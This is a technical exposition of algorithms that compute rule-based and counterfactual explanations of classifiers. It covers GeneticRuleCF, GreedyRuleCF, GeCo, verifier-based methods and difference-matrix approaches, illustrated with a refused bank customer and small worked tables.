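GeneticRuleCF keeps the population, the score, mutation and crossover, and adds counterfactual queries at three points. Before the first round, it queries the oracle with the empty rule and adds the resulting candidates to the starting population. During the search, it runs the query loop on the rules in the population to create more candidates. Before stopping, it queries the best five rules and accepts them only if the oracle finds no counterfactual for any of them.

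Candidates from queries have an advantage over those from mutation because a condition from a dual always excludes at least one exception, while a condition chosen at random may exclude none. A query can also lead to several new conditions in one step, while mutation adds them one at a time.

Queries are slow, so the algorithm creates candidates from them only once every three rounds, or when the best five rules are all data-consistent. Geng and colleagues found that this schedule saved the most time with little effect on the rules. The algorithm also stores whether the oracle found a counterfactual for each candidate, so that the same query both extends a rule and checks it.

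Mutation and crossover can still leave redundant conditions in a valid rule. An optional final stage removes them by dropping one condition at a time and querying the oracle about the shorter rule. If the oracle finds no counterfactual, the condition was redundant and is left out. Geng and colleagues repeat this until no redundant condition remains. With a reliable oracle, however, one query per condition is enough, because a necessary condition stays necessary when others are removed.

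The result is irreducible, but it depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the conditions. Take a valid rule for the customer that combines both branches:

- age at most 50;
- accounts at least 4;
- accounts at most 4;
- income at most 500;
- debt at least 10,000.

If the algorithm tries the income condition first, it can drop that condition, and the remaining four are all necessary. If it tries "accounts at most 4" first, it can drop that and then the debt condition, which leaves the three-condition rule.

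Geng and colleagues say they use a genetic algorithm partly because it returns a diverse set of rules, which may be more informative to the user than a single rule. However, the score does not reward diversity. For the refused customer, the three-condition rule scores highest. Six valid rules with four conditions tie for the other four places, and five of them are the top rule with a redundant condition added. The sixth is the rule about debt, which the customer might therefore never see. In the experiments, the algorithm removed redundant conditions only from the top rule, to save time.

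### GreedyRuleCF

GreedyRuleCF creates candidates only by querying. It keeps them in a queue ordered by number of conditions, with the shortest first, and repeats the following steps:

1. Query the first candidate in the queue.
2. If the oracle finds no counterfactual, return this candidate and stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the candidate, extend it with each minimal hitting set of the duals, and put the extensions in the queue.
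4. Keep the first q candidates and discard the rest.

For the refused customer, the algorithm might need only three queries. The first is for the empty rule. If it returns the 51-year-old and the applicant with three accounts, the queue then contains only "age at most 50, accounts at least 4". The second query, for that rule, produces the two branches. The third is for the three-condition rule, which is now first in the queue. The oracle finds no counterfactual, so the algorithm returns this rule without checking the other branch.

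### When GreedyRuleCF returns a smallest rule

Geng and colleagues argue that GreedyRuleCF must end with a consistent rule, because its candidates keep getting longer and cannot exceed 2n conditions. They also report from experiments that these rules are the smallest. The duality theorem can be used to prove that the rules are the smallest if the oracle never misses a counterfactual and the algorithm generates every minimal hitting set and never discards candidates from the queue.

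Let V be any valid rule. The main step is to show that until the algorithm stops, the queue always holds a candidate whose conditions all belong to V. The queue starts with the empty rule, which qualifies because it has no conditions. Suppose R is such a candidate and the algorithm removes it because the oracle has found counterfactuals. By the duality theorem, V contains at least one condition from each of their duals, so the conditions of V include a minimal hitting set H for these duals. The algorithm forms new candidates by adding each minimal hitting set to R separately. One of them is R together with H, which replaces R because all its conditions belong to V. If the algorithm removes some other candidate, R stays in the queue.

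Let V be a smallest rule. The queue always holds a candidate with no more conditions than V, and the algorithm always takes the shortest candidate, so the first consistent candidate it takes is no longer than V. The algorithm returns this candidate, which therefore has the fewest conditions possible and needs no final stage to remove redundant ones.

The proof works for any number of counterfactuals per query. Asking for more reduces the number of rounds but can greatly increase the number of hitting sets in each round. For example, ten duals with three conditions each and no conditions in common have 3^10, or 59,049, minimal hitting sets.

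In an appendix, Geng and colleagues assume that everything the oracle returns is a genuine counterfactual and that it returns at least one whenever any exist. Running the classifier once on each answer checks the first assumption, but there is no such check for the second. GeCo, the search program they use as the oracle, can miss counterfactuals, and GreedyRuleCF may then stop at a rule too short to be valid.

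Geng and colleagues also want an oracle that makes no unnecessary changes, so that unnecessary conditions do not enter the rule. Suppose the oracle returns an applicant with three accounts and an income of 600, when three accounts alone would have been enough for approval. The dual then includes an unnecessary income condition. Every valid rule still hits this dual, so the proof is unaffected. The extra condition only adds candidates to the queue, which makes the search slower.

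*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the greedy algorithm as choosing one shortest extension per round. An example in the paper shows why it is important to generate every minimal hitting set. It uses a small table of recorded predictions with five binary features, A to E, all of which have the value 1 in the instance to explain. Six recorded instances have a different prediction, and the sets of features in which they differ from the explained instance are {A}, {C}, {A, E}, {B, D}, {D, E} and {B, D, E}. The smallest hitting set is {A, C, D}. Suppose the search begins with B. It still has to add A and C, and either D or E to hit {D, E}. If it adds D, the result is {A, B, C, D}, in which B is redundant because D hits both sets that contain B.

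Unlike this description, the 2022 pseudocode keeps the other extensions in the queue, so {D} would remain a candidate alongside {B} and would lead to {A, C, D}. Geng and colleagues are inconsistent about how they form extensions. In the general method they add each minimal hitting set, but in their description of GeneticRuleCF the dual itself becomes the new candidate. For the customer, adding all of {income at most 500, debt at least 10,000} to "age at most 50, accounts at least 4" would skip the smallest rule and produce a longer one with a redundant debt condition.

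The pseudocode violates the remaining assumption because it cuts the queue to q entries in every round. The value of q is usually 50, or 20 for the large Yelp dataset. If a query led to 59,049 extensions of equal length, the algorithm would keep fewer than one in a thousand and might discard every extension that belongs to a smallest rule. With q set to 1, it would keep a single extension in each round, as Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues describe, and could return the same redundant rule.

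If the oracle is reliable, a shortened queue still produces a valid rule, but that rule may be neither the smallest nor irreducible. The removal stage of GeneticRuleCF could make it irreducible, using one query per condition. Guaranteeing a smallest rule would require keeping the whole queue, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Widening the thresholds

All three algorithms use only the explained instance's own values as thresholds, so their rules can be much narrower than the classifier's criterion. In an example from Geng and colleagues, an instance has the value 3 for a feature and the classifier's actual bound is 10, but the algorithms report the bound as 3. This rule is true but leaves out the instances between 3 and 10 that get the same prediction for the same reason.

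Two customers whom the bank refuses under the same criterion can therefore receive different rules. If the refused customer had an income of 300 instead of 500, her rule would cover only people with an income of at most 300, and she would not learn that the bank's limit is 500. Geng and colleagues accept the narrow bound because they want to explain the classifier's behaviour for one instance, and they leave wider bounds to future work.

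*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev et al., 2023) gives a method for widening rules after they are computed. It starts with equality rules, for which the problem is worse because they require exact values. Learning that a prediction holds for any height from 1.75 to 1.84 metres is more informative than learning that it holds for a height of exactly 1.825 metres. An inflated explanation replaces each required value with a set of values that includes the original. The prediction must be the same for every combination of values from these sets, and no set can be enlarged without breaking this guarantee.

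The procedure takes the features in the rule one at a time. For an ordered feature, it first tests whether the upper limit can rise to the top of the domain. If not, it raises the limit in small steps until some instance in the widened rule gets a different prediction, then undoes the last step. It treats the lower limit the same way. For a feature without an order, such as the colour of a car, it tries adding each of the other values in turn. The rule can therefore include conditions such as "the car is red, blue, green or black", which thresholds cannot express.

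One of the paper's examples is a formula for student grades. The final score is the larger of the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of the other marks (30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework). All marks are out of 10. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8 and gets a B. An irreducible equality rule for this grade is "quiz 5 and project 8".

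The procedure finds how far the quiz mark can rise by assuming the highest possible marks for the exam and homework, which contribute 7 points to the average. A quiz mark of 6.6 brings the average to 8.98, which is still a B, but 6.8 brings it to 9.04, which is an A. The quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project alone guarantees a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8, so the widened rule is that any student with a project mark in that range and a quiz mark of at most 6.6 gets a B. The upper limits are slightly lower than they could be because the marks change in steps of 0.2. Smaller steps would bring the limits closer to 6.67 and 9, and a binary search would reach the same precision with fewer checks.

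Each check is a counterfactual query, a search for an instance that satisfies the widened rule but gets a different prediction. Izza and colleagues answer these queries by encoding the classifier as logical formulas, but an oracle for a black box could answer them for the rules of Geng and colleagues. Binary search would need about ten queries to find the best threshold among a thousand possible incomes. If the oracle missed a counterfactual in one of them, the search could widen a valid rule past its true limit and make it false.

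Random forests and other models made of decision trees need no step size. The trees compare each feature with a finite number of split points, so changing a feature's value without crossing a split point never changes the prediction. The procedure can therefore add whole intervals at a time and find the exact limits. Izza and colleagues tested this on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. The procedure widened the rules on all but three datasets. It took 7.1 seconds per explanation on average, but on the slowest dataset the average was 144 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the original rule.

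### Finding the most general rule

Widening one feature at a time produces a rule that cannot be widened any further, but another rule may cover much more. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose income and savings add up to less than 1,000, and the customer has an income of 300 and savings of 200. If the procedure widens income first, the income limit rises to just under 800 and savings must stay at 200 or less. If it widens savings first, the savings limit rises to just under 700 and income must stay at 300 or less. The two rules cover areas of about 160,000 and 210,000. Neither order finds the rule with both limits just under 500, which would cover about 250,000.

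Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, search for the largest valid rule directly. They measure a rule's size by multiplying together the share of each feature's domain that the rule allows. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the largest valid rule allows ages from 60 to 80 and weights from 80 to 150 kg. This is a third of the age domain and 70% of the weight domain, so the rule covers 23% of the space. A rule that used the patient's own values as lower limits would cover 16%.

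Their algorithm keeps a list of all the counterexamples found so far, rather than a queue of partial rules, and alternates between two solvers. The first solver proposes the largest region that contains the explained instance and none of the listed counterexamples. The list starts empty, so the first proposal is the entire space. The second solver searches the proposed region for an instance with a different prediction. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the list and the first solver proposes a new region.

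For the patient, the first counterexample might be someone aged 55 with the same weight. If the classifier is a tree that splits age at 60, this rules out every region that includes an age below 60. The second might be someone who weighs 75 kg, which likewise rules out regions that include weights below 80 kg. The third proposed region is then correct, and the search finds no more counterexamples.

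The search stops at the first valid proposal, which is the largest valid region for much the same reason that GreedyRuleCF can guarantee a smallest rule. Every valid region excludes all the counterexamples on the list, so none can be larger than the current proposal, which is the largest region that excludes them. The same scheme finds smallest rules if the first solver proposes the smallest hitting set of the duals collected so far. This would give GreedyRuleCF's guarantee without a queue, but each proposal would require solving a hard optimization problem.

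Izza and colleagues note that the number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of features and the number of intervals per feature. In their tests on random forests for 12 datasets, the average number of proposals per explanation ranged from 2 to 141. The average time with the faster of two solvers ranged from 0.14 seconds to just over three minutes, whereas widening one feature at a time took less than a second on every dataset.

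The benefit of this extra time also varied. On six of the datasets, the largest rules covered on average at least twice as much of the space as the rules widened one feature at a time, and on one of them more than ten times as much. Average coverage rose from 5% to 18% on a dataset about appendicitis, but only from 52% to 54% on one about cars. In most cases the largest rules involved about as many features as the others, so their wider coverage did not make them harder to read.

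These figures count every part of the space equally, so a rule can cover a large share of the possible combinations of age and weight but few actual patients. Izza and colleagues also define a version of the measure that uses each interval's share of the training data instead of its share of the domain. This version still multiplies the shares of separate features, so the product can differ from the proportion of patients the rule covers when features are correlated, as age and weight may be.

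## How reliable is the search that certifies a rule?

Failing to find a counterfactual proves that a rule is globally consistent only if the search is complete, meaning that it always finds a counterfactual when one exists. An incomplete search may miss one without any sign that it has done so, and the algorithm may then accept a false rule. If the search does find a counterfactual, one call to the classifier confirms it.

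The search can miss some counterfactuals without harm, because one is enough to refute the candidate rule and extend it, but it must not return nothing for an invalid rule. Even if this error is rare, the risk accumulates in GreedyRuleCF, which may query many invalid candidates and stops at the first empty answer. Suppose the search wrongly returns nothing for 1% of invalid rules, independently each time. If GreedyRuleCF has to reject 30 invalid candidates before it reaches a valid one, it has a 26% chance of stopping too early. In the removal stage of GeneticRuleCF, the same error makes the algorithm drop a condition that the rule needs.

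### How GeCo works

The 2022 algorithms use GeCo as their oracle. Schleich and Zhang (2021) presented GeCo as a way to give refused customers advice in real time. Such advice is most useful when it involves few changes, so the search begins with instances that differ from the customer in one feature.

GeCo is a genetic algorithm, like GeneticRule, but its candidates are instances instead of rules. It starts with only the explained instance. With the default settings, it then takes these steps:

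1. For each feature, create up to 20 candidates that differ from the explained instance only in that feature.
2. Rank all the candidates and keep the best 100.
3. Create more candidates by changing one further feature in each survivor, with five new values per feature, and by combining the changes of pairs of survivors.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the best five candidates are all counterfactuals and none of them is new.

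The ranking gives each candidate a score, and lower is better. A counterfactual scores d, its distance from the explained instance, which lies between 0 and 1. Any other candidate x scores d + 1 + (1 − C(x)), where C(x) is the classifier's score for x. Every counterfactual therefore ranks above every other candidate. The other candidates rank higher the less they change the instance and the closer their classifier scores are to approval.

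GeCo draws new values from a table of recorded instances and is more likely to choose values that occur often. An analyst can also group features, such as postcode and city, so that GeCo uses only combinations of their values that occur in the table.

GeCo applies constraints on a single feature before the search begins. To check the rule "age at most 50, accounts at least 4", it removes all ages above 50 and all account counts below 4 from its lists of values, so every candidate it creates satisfies the rule. This suits a rule builder because each condition in a rule concerns only one feature. Constraints that link several features, such as the four extra years of age for a higher degree, need a repair step. If a candidate has the degree but not the extra years, GeCo also changes the age.

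Two techniques make the search faster. First, GeCo stores only the values that differ from the explained instance, because most candidates share nearly all their values with it. Candidates that change only age, for example, go into a table with a single column. In tests on four datasets, this made the stored population between 3 and 60 times smaller.

The other technique is partial evaluation, which simplifies the classifier by filling in the values that stay the same. If only age changes, a decision tree reduces to its tests on age. In a neural network, GeCo can compute the unchanged features' contribution to the first layer once and reuse it. Together, the two techniques made GeCo up to five times faster. Partial evaluation worked well for random forests but slowed down the larger of two neural networks. It also requires the classifier's code, so a user with only black-box access can't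 use it.

### Speed and quality in 2021

Schleich and Zhang compared GeCo with five other methods on 5,000 instances. The data came from Credit, a dataset about credit-card defaults in Taiwan, and Adult, US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

With a decision tree as the classifier, GeCo averaged less than 0.3 seconds per explanation, about 20 times faster than MACE, which translates the classifier into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. On the Credit dataset, GeCo's counterfactuals changed 1.27 features on average, compared with 3.39 for MACE. Both programs found a counterfactual every time. A method that only looked up recorded instances failed for 2.1% of the Adult cases because the data contained no suitable person.

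When the classifier was a neural network, a program called DiCE was about 15 times faster than GeCo. But DiCE changed more than five features on average, compared with 1.8 for GeCo, and its counterfactuals were more than four times as far from the explained instance.

### The comparison of thirteen systems

A program that gives good advice to customers may still be a poor oracle. Geng and colleagues list five things that a rule builder needs:

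- constraints that can change with every query;
- black-box access, so that the oracle works with any classifier;
- no missed answers;
- no useless changes, meaning changes that the counterfactual does not need;
- enough speed for many queries per rule.

They compared thirteen counterfactual programs on Adult with CARLA, a software library for testing such programs. The constraints were features that the programs had to leave unchanged. The table gives the results for a neural network with two hidden layers. "Useless changes" and "violations" are averages per counterfactual, where a violation is a change to one of the constrained features. FACE appears twice because it has two versions.

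| System | Useless changes | Violations | Success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.66 |
| Actionable Recourse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29% | 2.07 |
| DiCE | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.82 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.01 |
| CEM | 3.96 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Wachter | 4.44 | 1.00 | 50% | 15.52 |
| FACE (nearest neighbours) | 4.97 | 1.42 | 100% | 6.10 |
| FACE (fixed radius) | 5.15 | 1.47 | 98% | 6.27 |
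| CLUE | 7.79 | 1.26 | 100% | 1.55 |
| CRUDS | 11.81 | 1.31 | 42% | 4.80 |
| CCHVAE | – | – | 0% | 2.65 |
| REVISE | – | – | 0% | 7.40 |

Only GeCo had no useless changes, no violations and no failures. It also had none with a second classifier, a logistic regression, where it took 0.53 seconds. Actionable Recourse had none there either, but took 49 seconds. It approximates the classifier with a linear model, which may explain why it did so much better on the logistic regression than on the network.

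The other two systems, FOCUS and FeatureTweak, are for tree-based models, and Geng and colleagues tested them separately with different software libraries. FOCUS always found a counterfactual but made about four useless changes and one violation each time. FeatureTweak succeeded in 45% of cases with one classifier and 81% with the other.

Growing Spheres, which samples at increasing distances from the explained instance, came close to meeting the requirements. Its only failing in the table is that it makes useless changes, which slow a rule builder down but do not make its rules false. Many of these could be removed by undoing each change in turn and keeping the reversals that leave the prediction good, which takes one classifier call per change. Since Growing Spheres took a hundredth of a second, this combination might have been faster than GeCo.

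### Counterfactuals that GeCo can miss

A 100% success rate in this comparison does not mean that GeCo is complete. The constraints ruled out only a few changes, so most people probably had many counterfactuals, and finding any one of them counted as a success. But a rule builder's hardest queries are about rules that are almost valid, for which exceptions are rare.

GeCo cannot find some exceptions because it uses only recorded values. Suppose that nobody in the bank's records has a debt below 10,000. GeCo could then never propose the approved applicant with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000, so it would find no counterfactual to the rule "age at most 50, exactly four accounts", although that applicant refutes it. Running the search again could help if GeCo had missed the applicant by chance, but not in this case. Whether or not a rule should have to hold for unrecorded values, GeCo does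 not test it on them.

The ranking can also give the search too little guidance. If a classifier returns only 0 or 1, all candidates that are not counterfactuals have the same classifier score, so the ranking depends only on distance. A candidate with two of three necessary changes then ranks below one with a single trivial change.

Schleich and Zhang tested GeCo on artificial classifiers that required up to 12 changes, and it found a counterfactual for all 100 instances each time. However, these classifiers returned higher scores for candidates closer to the best counterfactual, so every step towards it improved a candidate's rank. The test shows that GeCo can find distant counterfactuals when scores rise as candidates get closer to them, but a real classifier's scores may not follow this pattern.

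GeCo also examines only a tiny part of the space. For the Yelp reviews, it considered about 43,000 candidates per explanation, whereas the ten-feature rule in the earlier Yelp example covers 10^24 instances. If the candidates were a random sample of those instances and none were an exception, we could conclude with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than 0.007% of the instances the rule covers. But GeCo concentrates on instances close to the explained one, so finding no exception does not support even this statistical claim.

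GeCo's published search loop ends only when it has counterfactuals to return, so a program that uses it to check a valid rule needs a limit on the number of rounds. "None found" then means that GeCo found none before reaching the limit. A higher limit makes the check more thorough but slower. Geng and colleagues measured average GeCo times of 0.09 seconds on Credit and 0.13 seconds on Adult, both with decision trees as classifiers, and about two seconds on Yelp and Fico, a credit-risk dataset, both with neural networks.

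The paper describes GeCo as the best system found, but unstable in extreme cases. Some of the finished rules for Fico and Yelp turned out to be false. The paper also uses GeCo to evaluate the finished rules, so both the algorithm and the evaluation would miss an exception that involves an unrecorded value.

### Searches that can prove a rule

The logic solvers described earlier, which need access to the classifier's structure, are complete. They either return a counterfactual that satisfies the rule or prove that none exists.

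Verifiers for neural networks work in a similar way. Many of the networks they handle consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a verifier assumes which units output 0, the rest of the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, so the verifier has to rule out large numbers of them at once.

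The extra certainty takes time. When Schleich and Zhang tried to include random forests in their comparison, MACE needed 30 minutes on average per counterfactual, so they used a single decision tree instead.

Huang and Marques-Silva showed how to compute rules with verifiers built to test robustness in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023). A robustness query checks whether any input within a distance ε of a given instance gets a different prediction. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each in turn, using one query per feature, much like the removal stage of GeneticRuleCF. The resulting equality rule is irreducible if the verifier is complete and reports only genuine counterfactuals.

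The algorithm can also safely handle a verifier that times out, by assuming that a counterfactual exists and keeping the feature fixed. The rule remains valid but may include a feature it does not need. With GeCo, the rule may instead be invalid, because the algorithms of Geng and colleagues treat an empty answer as proof that no counterfactual exists. Assuming that one exists would not work either. GeCo can never prove that there is none, so the removal stage would never drop a condition, and GreedyRuleCF would have no dual with which to extend its candidate.

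Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five input features and 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier logic-based methods could explain networks with only about 20 units. Computing one rule took between 1.5 seconds and 4.8 hours. With the distance ε set to 0.1, at least one query exceeded the 80-minute limit for 29 of the 135 rules. With ε at 0.05, this happened for only six. For one instance, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the time from three seconds to 35 minutes.

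These rules hold only within the chosen distance, so they are not globally consistent. In an example from the paper, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The instance to explain has the value 1 for all three features. If the changes can add up to at most 1, the rule "x₁ = 1" is valid, because 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3. Without this limit, x₂ could be 4, and the sum of 5 would change the output. A globally consistent rule has to fix all three features.

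The restriction could remove most of the rule's value for the refused customer. Suppose incomes in the bank's data range from 0 to 10,000 and the bank rescales them to between 0 and 1. If ε limits the change in each feature to 0.05, the rule covers only people whose income is within 500 of hers. She could not use it to compare herself with someone who earns 2,000.

### Larger networks

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a complete verifier to find minimal sets of features whose change alters the prediction. Missed counterfactuals are less harmful in this task. The algorithm tries dropping each feature in turn, and if the verifier misses a counterfactual, the algorithm keeps a feature it could have dropped. Changing the remaining features can still alter the prediction, but the set may not be minimal.

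Izza and Marques-Silva tested networks that recognize handwritten digits or traffic signs. Images have hundreds of pixels, so testing one pixel per query takes too long. Their baseline uses binary search to test groups of pixels, but for three of the five networks it never finished within four hours. Their new algorithm tests several groups in parallel, using 30 processes. It finished every time, and its average time per network ranged from 18 seconds to 16 minutes.

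The resulting sets were large, with averages from 66 to 572 pixels. These explanations also apply only within a given distance, at most 0.15 in these tests.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, made rule-finding faster by giving up completeness without allowing false rules. Their program computes upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs instead of the exact values. If the bounds show that the prediction cannot change, the rule is valid. Otherwise, a counterfactual may or may not exist, and the program keeps the features fixed.

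The bounds can also show that many features are safe to free together. Two features may be harmless individually but change the prediction in combination, so FAME adds up the most that each feature could contribute to a rival class. Suppose the predicted class leads its rival by 1.0 and three pixels could reduce this lead by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Any two can be freed together, but the bounds do not show that freeing all three is safe, since together they might reduce the lead by 1.2. After freeing a group, FAME computes tighter bounds and looks for more features to free.

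Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, which uses an exact verifier, on four networks for digits and traffic signs. On average, FAME took five to nine seconds and VERIX+ took 14 seconds to three minutes. The largest gain was on a traffic-sign network, where FAME's rules averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, while VERIX+'s averaged 338 features and took 185 seconds. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's rules were longer, at 333 features compared with 313. The team also applied FAME to a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs. All these rules hold only within a small distance of the original image.

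FAME and GeCo are both incomplete, so FAME may fail to certify a valid rule and GeCo may certify a false one. A rule builder with access to the model could combine a fast heuristic search with a complete verifier. When the heuristic finds a counterfactual, one call to the classifier confirms it, so the verifier would only have to check the candidates for which the heuristic finds none. Boumazouza and colleagues do something similar in an optional second phase, where a fast search for counterfactuals identifies features that the rule must keep and an exact verifier then tests the others.

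### A query language for explanations

For some models, such as single decision trees, checking a rule is easy and the hard part is choosing among the possible rules. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language, ExplAIner, that lets users specify the kind of explanation they want instead of writing a separate algorithm for each kind. The language applies to classifiers with yes-or-no features and two classes.

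Two of the language's basic tests check equality rules. One checks whether all instances with certain feature values get a positive prediction, and the other checks whether they all get a negative one. Users can combine these tests with comparisons between rules, for example to require that no valid rule fixes fewer features. An earlier language, FOIL, cannot express this requirement even for decision trees.

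If the basic tests take polynomial time, each ExplAIner query can be answered with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the model is. A SAT solver checks whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true, and given enough time, it will find such an assignment if one exists. Arenas and colleagues also define a related language for computing explanations, such as a smallest rule, with a polynomial number of calls. Both results apply to decision trees and to certain logical circuits. They limit only the number of calls, and the time per call can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

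## What rules can be computed from a table of recorded predictions?

A table of recorded predictions can replace the oracle. Every recorded instance whose prediction differs from that of the explained instance is a counterfactual, and a rule is data-consistent if it excludes all of them. The table already contains all of these counterfactuals, so no search can miss one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes explanations of this kind as a rigorous alternative to those from Anchors. However, the rules are guaranteed to hold only for the instances in the table.

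### The difference matrix

The earlier example by Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, with features A to E, comes from a nine-row table small enough to work through by hand. Row 9 is the instance to explain. A string gives the values of the five features in order, so 11100 means A, B and C are 1 and D and E are 0.

| Row | Values of A to E | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11100 | 0 |
| 2 | 01111 | 0 |
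| 3 | 11011 | 0 |
| 4 | 01110 | 0 |
| 5 | 10101 | 0 |
| 6 | 10100 | 0 |
| 7 | 10111 | 1 |
| 8 | 11001 | 1 |
| 9 | 11111 | 1 |

Rows 1 to 6 have the other prediction. The difference matrix compares each of them with row 9 and has a 1 where the values differ and a 0 where they agree:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | Differing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {D, E} |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {A} |
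| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {C} |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | {A, E} |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {B, D} |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {B, D, E} |

A rule corresponds to a set of columns. For example, the condition "A = 1" excludes rows 2 and 4, which have a 1 in column A. The duality theorem, applied to the table instead of the whole space, implies that a rule is data-consistent exactly when its columns hit every row, meaning each row has a 1 in at least one of them.

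The rows {A, E} and {B, D, E} each contain a smaller row, so they add no requirement. The minimal rows are {A}, {C}, {D, E} and {B, D}. Every rule must include A and C. D is in both of the remaining rows, so adding it is enough, while a rule without D needs both B and E. The irreducible rules are therefore {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}. Of the 32 possible sets of columns, only five are data-consistent: these two, {A, B, C, D}, {A, C, D, E} and the full set.

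For tables, let m be the number of features and n the number of rows (in the earlier formulas, n was the number of features). Building the matrix takes at most mn comparisons of single values.

With numerical features such as debt, the rules depend on when two values count as different. Under strict equality, a feature whose value is unique to each person has a 1 in every row, so it forms a data-consistent rule by itself. A bank could then tell the refused customer that it refuses everyone with a debt of exactly 10,000.37, a rule that covers nobody else. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues mention two remedies. One divides the range of values into intervals and compares the intervals. The other treats two values as the same if they differ by less than a chosen amount α, so the condition becomes "debt within α of 10,000.37".

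Rudin and Shaposhnik use thresholds, which give each feature an "at least" column and an "at most" column. Each row of the matrix is then the dual of a recorded instance.

A row of zeros would mean that no rule is data-consistent, because no column could hit it. Rudin and Shaposhnik point out that this cannot happen when all the predictions come from one model, since a model gives identical instances the same prediction. It can happen if the table records actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, or if the bank changed its model partway through. Coarse intervals can also cause it by making two different people look identical.

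The method also works for numerical predictions, such as credit scores. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as different only if they differ by more than a chosen amount δ. If δ is 10 and the explained score is 640, a recorded score of 655 adds a row to the matrix, but a score of 645 does not.

### Finding one irreducible rule

The simplest method deletes features one at a time, like the removal stage of GeneticRuleCF, but a pass through the table replaces each query to the oracle. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use it to find what they call a dataset-based abductive explanation, which is an irreducible data-consistent rule with equality conditions. Each pass compares up to m values in each of n rows, and there is one pass per feature, so the total time is O(m²n). (This notation means that the time grows at most in proportion to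 m²n.)

Marques-Silva and colleagues reduced the time to O(mn) with an algorithm that later work calls FastAXp. For each row of the difference matrix, the algorithm keeps a counter of how many features in the current rule hit that row. To test a feature, it subtracts 1 from the counter of every row that the feature hits. If a counter reaches 0, no other feature in the rule hits that row, so the algorithm keeps the feature and restores the counters. Otherwise, it drops the feature.

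Here is the run on the four minimal rows, with the features in alphabetical order. Each line shows the counters after the subtraction.

| Feature tested | {A} | {C} | {D, E} | {B, D} | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | keep and restore |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | drop |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | keep and restore |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | keep and restore |
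| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | drop |

The result is {A, C, D}. The algorithm reads each column at most twice, once to subtract it and once to restore it, so it takes at most about 2mn steps. Deletion takes longer because it rereads all the remaining features each time it tests one, whereas this algorithm keeps a summary of them in its counters. Marques-Silva and colleagues call their algorithm optimal because building the matrix also takes time proportional to mn.

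Both methods return an irreducible rule, but which rule they return depends on the order in which they test the features. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues report {A, B, C, E} as FastAXp's answer for this table. The algorithm gives that answer if it tests D before both B and E, because D is redundant while both are still in the rule. If it tests B or E first, it drops that feature, and D becomes necessary. In a random order, D comes before both B and E one time in three, so the algorithm would return the longer rule that often.

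### Finding a smallest rule

Rudin and Shaposhnik find a smallest rule with an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each feature p has a variable b_p that is 1 if the rule includes the feature and 0 if not. The program minimizes the sum of these variables and has one constraint per row of the difference matrix, requiring the rule to include at least one of the features that differ. For the example, it minimizes b_A + b_B + b_C + b_D + b_E subject to:

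- b_A ≥ 1
- b_C ≥ 1
- b_D + b_E ≥ 1
- b_B + b_D ≥ 1

The constraints from the other two rows follow from these. The first two constraints require A and C to be in the rule, and the others require at least one more feature. Setting b_D to 1 satisfies both of the others, so {A, C, D} is the smallest rule. Papers that compare this method with others call it MinSetCover, OptConsistentRule or MinAXp.

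Marques-Silva and colleagues express the same problem in logic. The rows become hard constraints, and each feature gets a soft constraint to leave it out. A MaxSAT solver then satisfies all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can.

For large tables, Rudin and Shaposhnik suggest a greedy approximation that repeatedly adds the feature that hits the most rows not yet hit. In the full matrix, D and E each hit three rows, A and B each hit two, and C hits one, so the algorithm can start with D or E. If it starts with D, it adds A and then C, which gives the smallest rule. If it starts with E, it needs three more features to hit the remaining rows {A}, {C} and {B, D}. The result is either {A, B, C, E} or {A, C, D, E}, and E is redundant in the second.

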